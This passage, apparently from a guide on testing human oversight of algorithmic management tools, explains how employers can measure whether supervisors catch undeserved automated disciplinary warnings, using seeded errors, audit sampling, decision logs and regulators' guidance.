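One is to have a second person review the case. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which she sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, in which both people judge without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review is better for measurement, since a reviewer who has seen the first answer may simply repeat it. Agreement still needs careful reading. If two people each reject 10% of warnings at random, they will agree on 82% of cases. A common correction is:

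agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 91% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that their judgments are right, because both reviewers may rely on a dashboard that leaves out training hours.

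Later evidence is stronger. For example, a repair log entry on Thursday may show that the scanner failed on Wednesday. But most warnings are never confirmed this way.

Appeals reveal some mistakes, and the Dutch authority recommends tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. But a 40% success rate on appeals doesn't mean that 40% of warnings were undeserved, because many workers with good grounds never complain. Appeals also miss warnings that a supervisor wrongly cancelled, since nobody contests those.

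The most representative method is to audit a random sample of both approvals and rejections. Suppose supervisors approve 900 warnings and reject 100. Auditors check 90 of the approvals and find nine undeserved, then check 50 of the rejections and find that 40 of those warnings were undeserved. Adding up the sample suggests that supervisors caught 40 of 49 undeserved warnings, or 82%. But the auditors checked half of the rejections and only a tenth of the approvals, so they have to scale each part up:

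| | Audited | Undeserved in the sample | Estimated undeserved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 approved | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 rejected | 50 | 40 | 80 |

Supervisors therefore caught about 80 of 170 undeserved warnings, or 47%. An employer that forgot this step would greatly overestimate how well its oversight works.

The EDPS points out that auditors who sample cases usually find errors after the harm is done, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low. An employer that finds nine undeserved warnings in a sample of 90 should also look for the other 81 or so among the warnings it didn't sample, starting with cases that share the same cause.

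Auditors, like supervisors, may also disagree about which standard of fairness to apply rather than about the facts, and more evidence won't settle that. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that anyone measuring how well people detect unfairness has to choose a standard for it. The employer should write that standard down before the audit, or a supervisor could fail under a rule nobody had told him about.

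### Small numbers and different groups

Anna caught 15 of 20 seeded errors. With so few errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 53% to 89%, so the test can't show whether she is better than a colleague who caught 13. If she caught 150 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%. But if one case in ten contains a seeded error, that would require 2,000 cases, which would take a supervisor who handles 60 a week more than seven months. An employer with ten supervisors can combine their results to judge the process, but shouldn't rank them on 20 seeded errors each.

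Splitting the seeded errors by worker group leaves even fewer in each group. Suppose 15 of Anna's 20 seeded errors affected day workers and five affected night workers, and she caught 13 of the day errors (87%) and two of the night errors (40%). If she treated both groups alike and caught 15 errors in total, she would still catch two or fewer of the five night errors about 7% of the time. The result is a good reason to test again with equal numbers of seeded errors in each group, but not to accuse her of neglecting the night shift.

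Equal hit rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. If older scanners cause 20 undeserved warnings on the night shift and ten on the day shift, a supervisor who catches 75% of each still lets through an average of five for night workers and 2.5 for day workers. He is equally careful with both groups, but night workers receive twice as many undeserved warnings. In a later paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum note that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. In this example, the employer can test how careful the supervisor is, but still has to replace the scanners to correct the difference between shifts.

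### What to record about each decision

Most of these measures depend on a log. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, asks organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. A log of overrides alone would leave out the cases in which a supervisor missed something, so the software should record approvals in the same detail. For the worker whose scanner failed, an invented entry might look like this:

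| What to record | Entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor saw | Score 73, threshold 75, scanner status "not checked" | To judge him by what he could have known |
| Data and model version | Scans up to Sunday midnight, formula version 12 | To repeat the calculation |
| Time spent | Opened at 14:02, decided at 14:09 | To find cases that need a closer look |
| Evidence opened | Scan timeline | To see what he had a chance to notice |
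| Change | Warning cancelled, four hours marked invalid | To trace later effects |
| Reason | Device fault: "rate recovered on new scanner" | To check the explanation and group similar cases |
| Outcome | Repair log confirmed the fault on Thursday | To learn whether he was right |

The software has to store the screen as the supervisor saw it when making the decision. If someone corrects the data a week later and the score rises to 78, a supervisor who approved the warning at 73 will appear to have ignored a passing score. The outcome is often not known until weeks after the decision, so somebody has to be responsible for adding it to the record.

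The reason can contain sensitive information. In another of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. The supervisor only needs to log "Medical appointment, confirmed", without naming the treatment.

### Recognising a sign-off

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, this figure alone doesn't show how carefully the officers reviewed the recommendations. In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system's outputs and could not show that they had genuinely assessed them, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019).

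An employer can look for that second part in the log. Sixty approvals in two minutes, with no evidence opened and the same reason code each time, are almost certainly sign-offs. A subtler check is whether decisions change with the facts. If a supervisor approves 97% of warnings both when the screen shows a scanner fault and when it doesn't, the fault evidently doesn't affect his decisions.

Review times are harder to interpret. A supervisor who watched the scanner fail and spoke to the worker on the floor may need only ten seconds at the screen. Another may leave a case open for twenty minutes while at lunch. The Dutch authority says there is no ideal review time, because it depends on the context.

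The employer can learn more by combining review times with seeded errors. Suppose Anna caught three of the eight seeded errors she reviewed in less than 20 seconds, and all 12 of those she spent longer on. The difference is too large to put down to chance. But it doesn't prove that a minimum review time would help, since she may slow down *because* something looks wrong. The five errors she missed may have looked normal, and she might still have missed them after another minute on the same screen. The employer should examine those five cases before it changes anything.

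### Learning from overrides

An override usually fixes one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many cases together and changes the system, the task or the organisation. The paper also describes a compliance layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

Suppose supervisors reject 40 warnings in a month and auditors confirm their reasons. Eighteen of the warnings involved device faults, 12 of them on the same scanner. Fourteen involved training hours that no one had logged. In the other eight, the supervisor accepted the worker's explanation for a bad day. The employer should replace the scanner, have the program check the repair log, and change the rule to exclude scheduled training. The eight individual explanations probably require no change, because they have nothing in common that a rule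 could cover.

None of this involves retraining, which means fitting a model again with newer data. Retraining makes sense when the old patterns no longer hold, for example because a new bus stop has changed when customers arrive. Even then, the program should learn from how many customers came, not from the manager's guess.

Warnings have no such count, so a vendor may use supervisors' decisions as the correct answers. Suppose a supervisor sees 50 warnings for day workers and 50 for night workers, all with the same kind of gap in the scans. He knows the day workers well and cancels 40 of their warnings, but only ten of the night workers'. A model trained to predict his decisions will excuse a gap more often for day workers than for night workers. Removing the shift from the data may not help, because the times of the scans reveal it.

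After retraining, the software will stop flagging most day workers with gaps but will keep flagging most night workers with gaps. The supervisor will override it less often because it already does what he would have done. Anyone who looks only at the override rate will conclude that the software has improved.

Approving warnings without reading them also gives the model false confirmation. If Ben approves 176 warnings this way, the model will treat all of them as evidence that the software was right, including the 17 or 18 that were undeserved.

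In its audit guidance, the ICO asks for documented controls to stop human reviewers from introducing errors into the system's future decisions, and for a way to re-review or overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". The guidance gives no figures on how often reviewers introduce such errors. A careful employer would retrain the system only on decisions that auditors have checked, then run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare how often each wrongly flags day and night workers. It should keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

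### When the log discourages overrides

A supervisor who knows that the employer records every click may decide that agreeing is safer. Something like this happened in Poland's public employment offices, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could correct the result but rarely did. The Dutch authority reports that their handbook told them the system recorded any change. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

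The EDPS also mentions causes other than the log: heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and local managers who discouraged or even forbade overrides. But under the handbook and the warning, only advisers who changed something took a risk. An employer that questions approvals as often as rejections reduces that pressure.

Closer monitoring also gives supervisors new ways to look diligent. If they learn that decisions made in under 30 seconds attract attention, they will keep each case open slightly longer without reviewing it more carefully. A supervisor whose employer scores his review times, hit rate and opened files is himself under algorithmic management, and his scores have the same measurement problems as his team's.

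The employer should therefore tell supervisors that it runs tests, though not when, and show them their own results. Reports to head office can combine supervisors' figures unless there are signs of fraud or of a supervisor persistently signing off without checking. Feedback has to include the correct answer and the evidence for it, as in luggage screening, because supervisors can't learn what they missed from a hit rate alone.

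Promising never to use the log against anyone would go too far, because workers need some protection from a supervisor who has enough time and still approves everything unread, or who cancels warnings only for friends. The Dutch authority says reviewers shouldn't be punished for making a mistake when they go against the algorithm, but the organisation must still be able to assess the quality of their work. If a log entry looks suspicious, the organisation should talk to the supervisor and check their workload before disciplining them.

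### Proposals and standards for testing

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test whether an organisation meets the oversight requirements of the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers can also run an empirical test to see whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap, but Ben could pass every item without overseeing effectively. The empirical test would reveal this, but it requires people who can design such studies, and the result may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

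Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. That saves money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so a small seeded-error test should be standard for disciplinary warnings. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

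In 2025, standards bodies were still developing guidance, including an international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC CD 42105, and a European framework on trustworthy AI. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the act's requirements to specific checks, such as whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and whether it keeps an audit trail. Those checks would show that Anna and Ben both have a working "reject" button and a log, but not that only one of them uses the button sensibly. The Dutch authority's guidelines go further by including tests with planted errors. The authority published them in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government news item.

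There is little evidence from workplaces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a template for documenting who oversees what and applies it to examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. This is useful, but the exercise didn't measure whether anyone caught errors. Threat Image Projection is an established practice, but luggage screeners look for objects that are either present or not. None of these proposals reports a trial with managers who review rosters or disciplinary warnings.

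An employer can estimate the cost of such a test. If it takes 12 minutes to establish the right answer for each case, preparing 200 cases takes 40 hours, or £1,000 at £25 an hour. Each supervisor then needs as much time to review the cases as he normally gets, or the results won't show how well he reviews decisions in his actual job. A small employer might ask its vendor to supply the cases, but it should still add some of its own, because a vendor can plant only the errors it has thought of.
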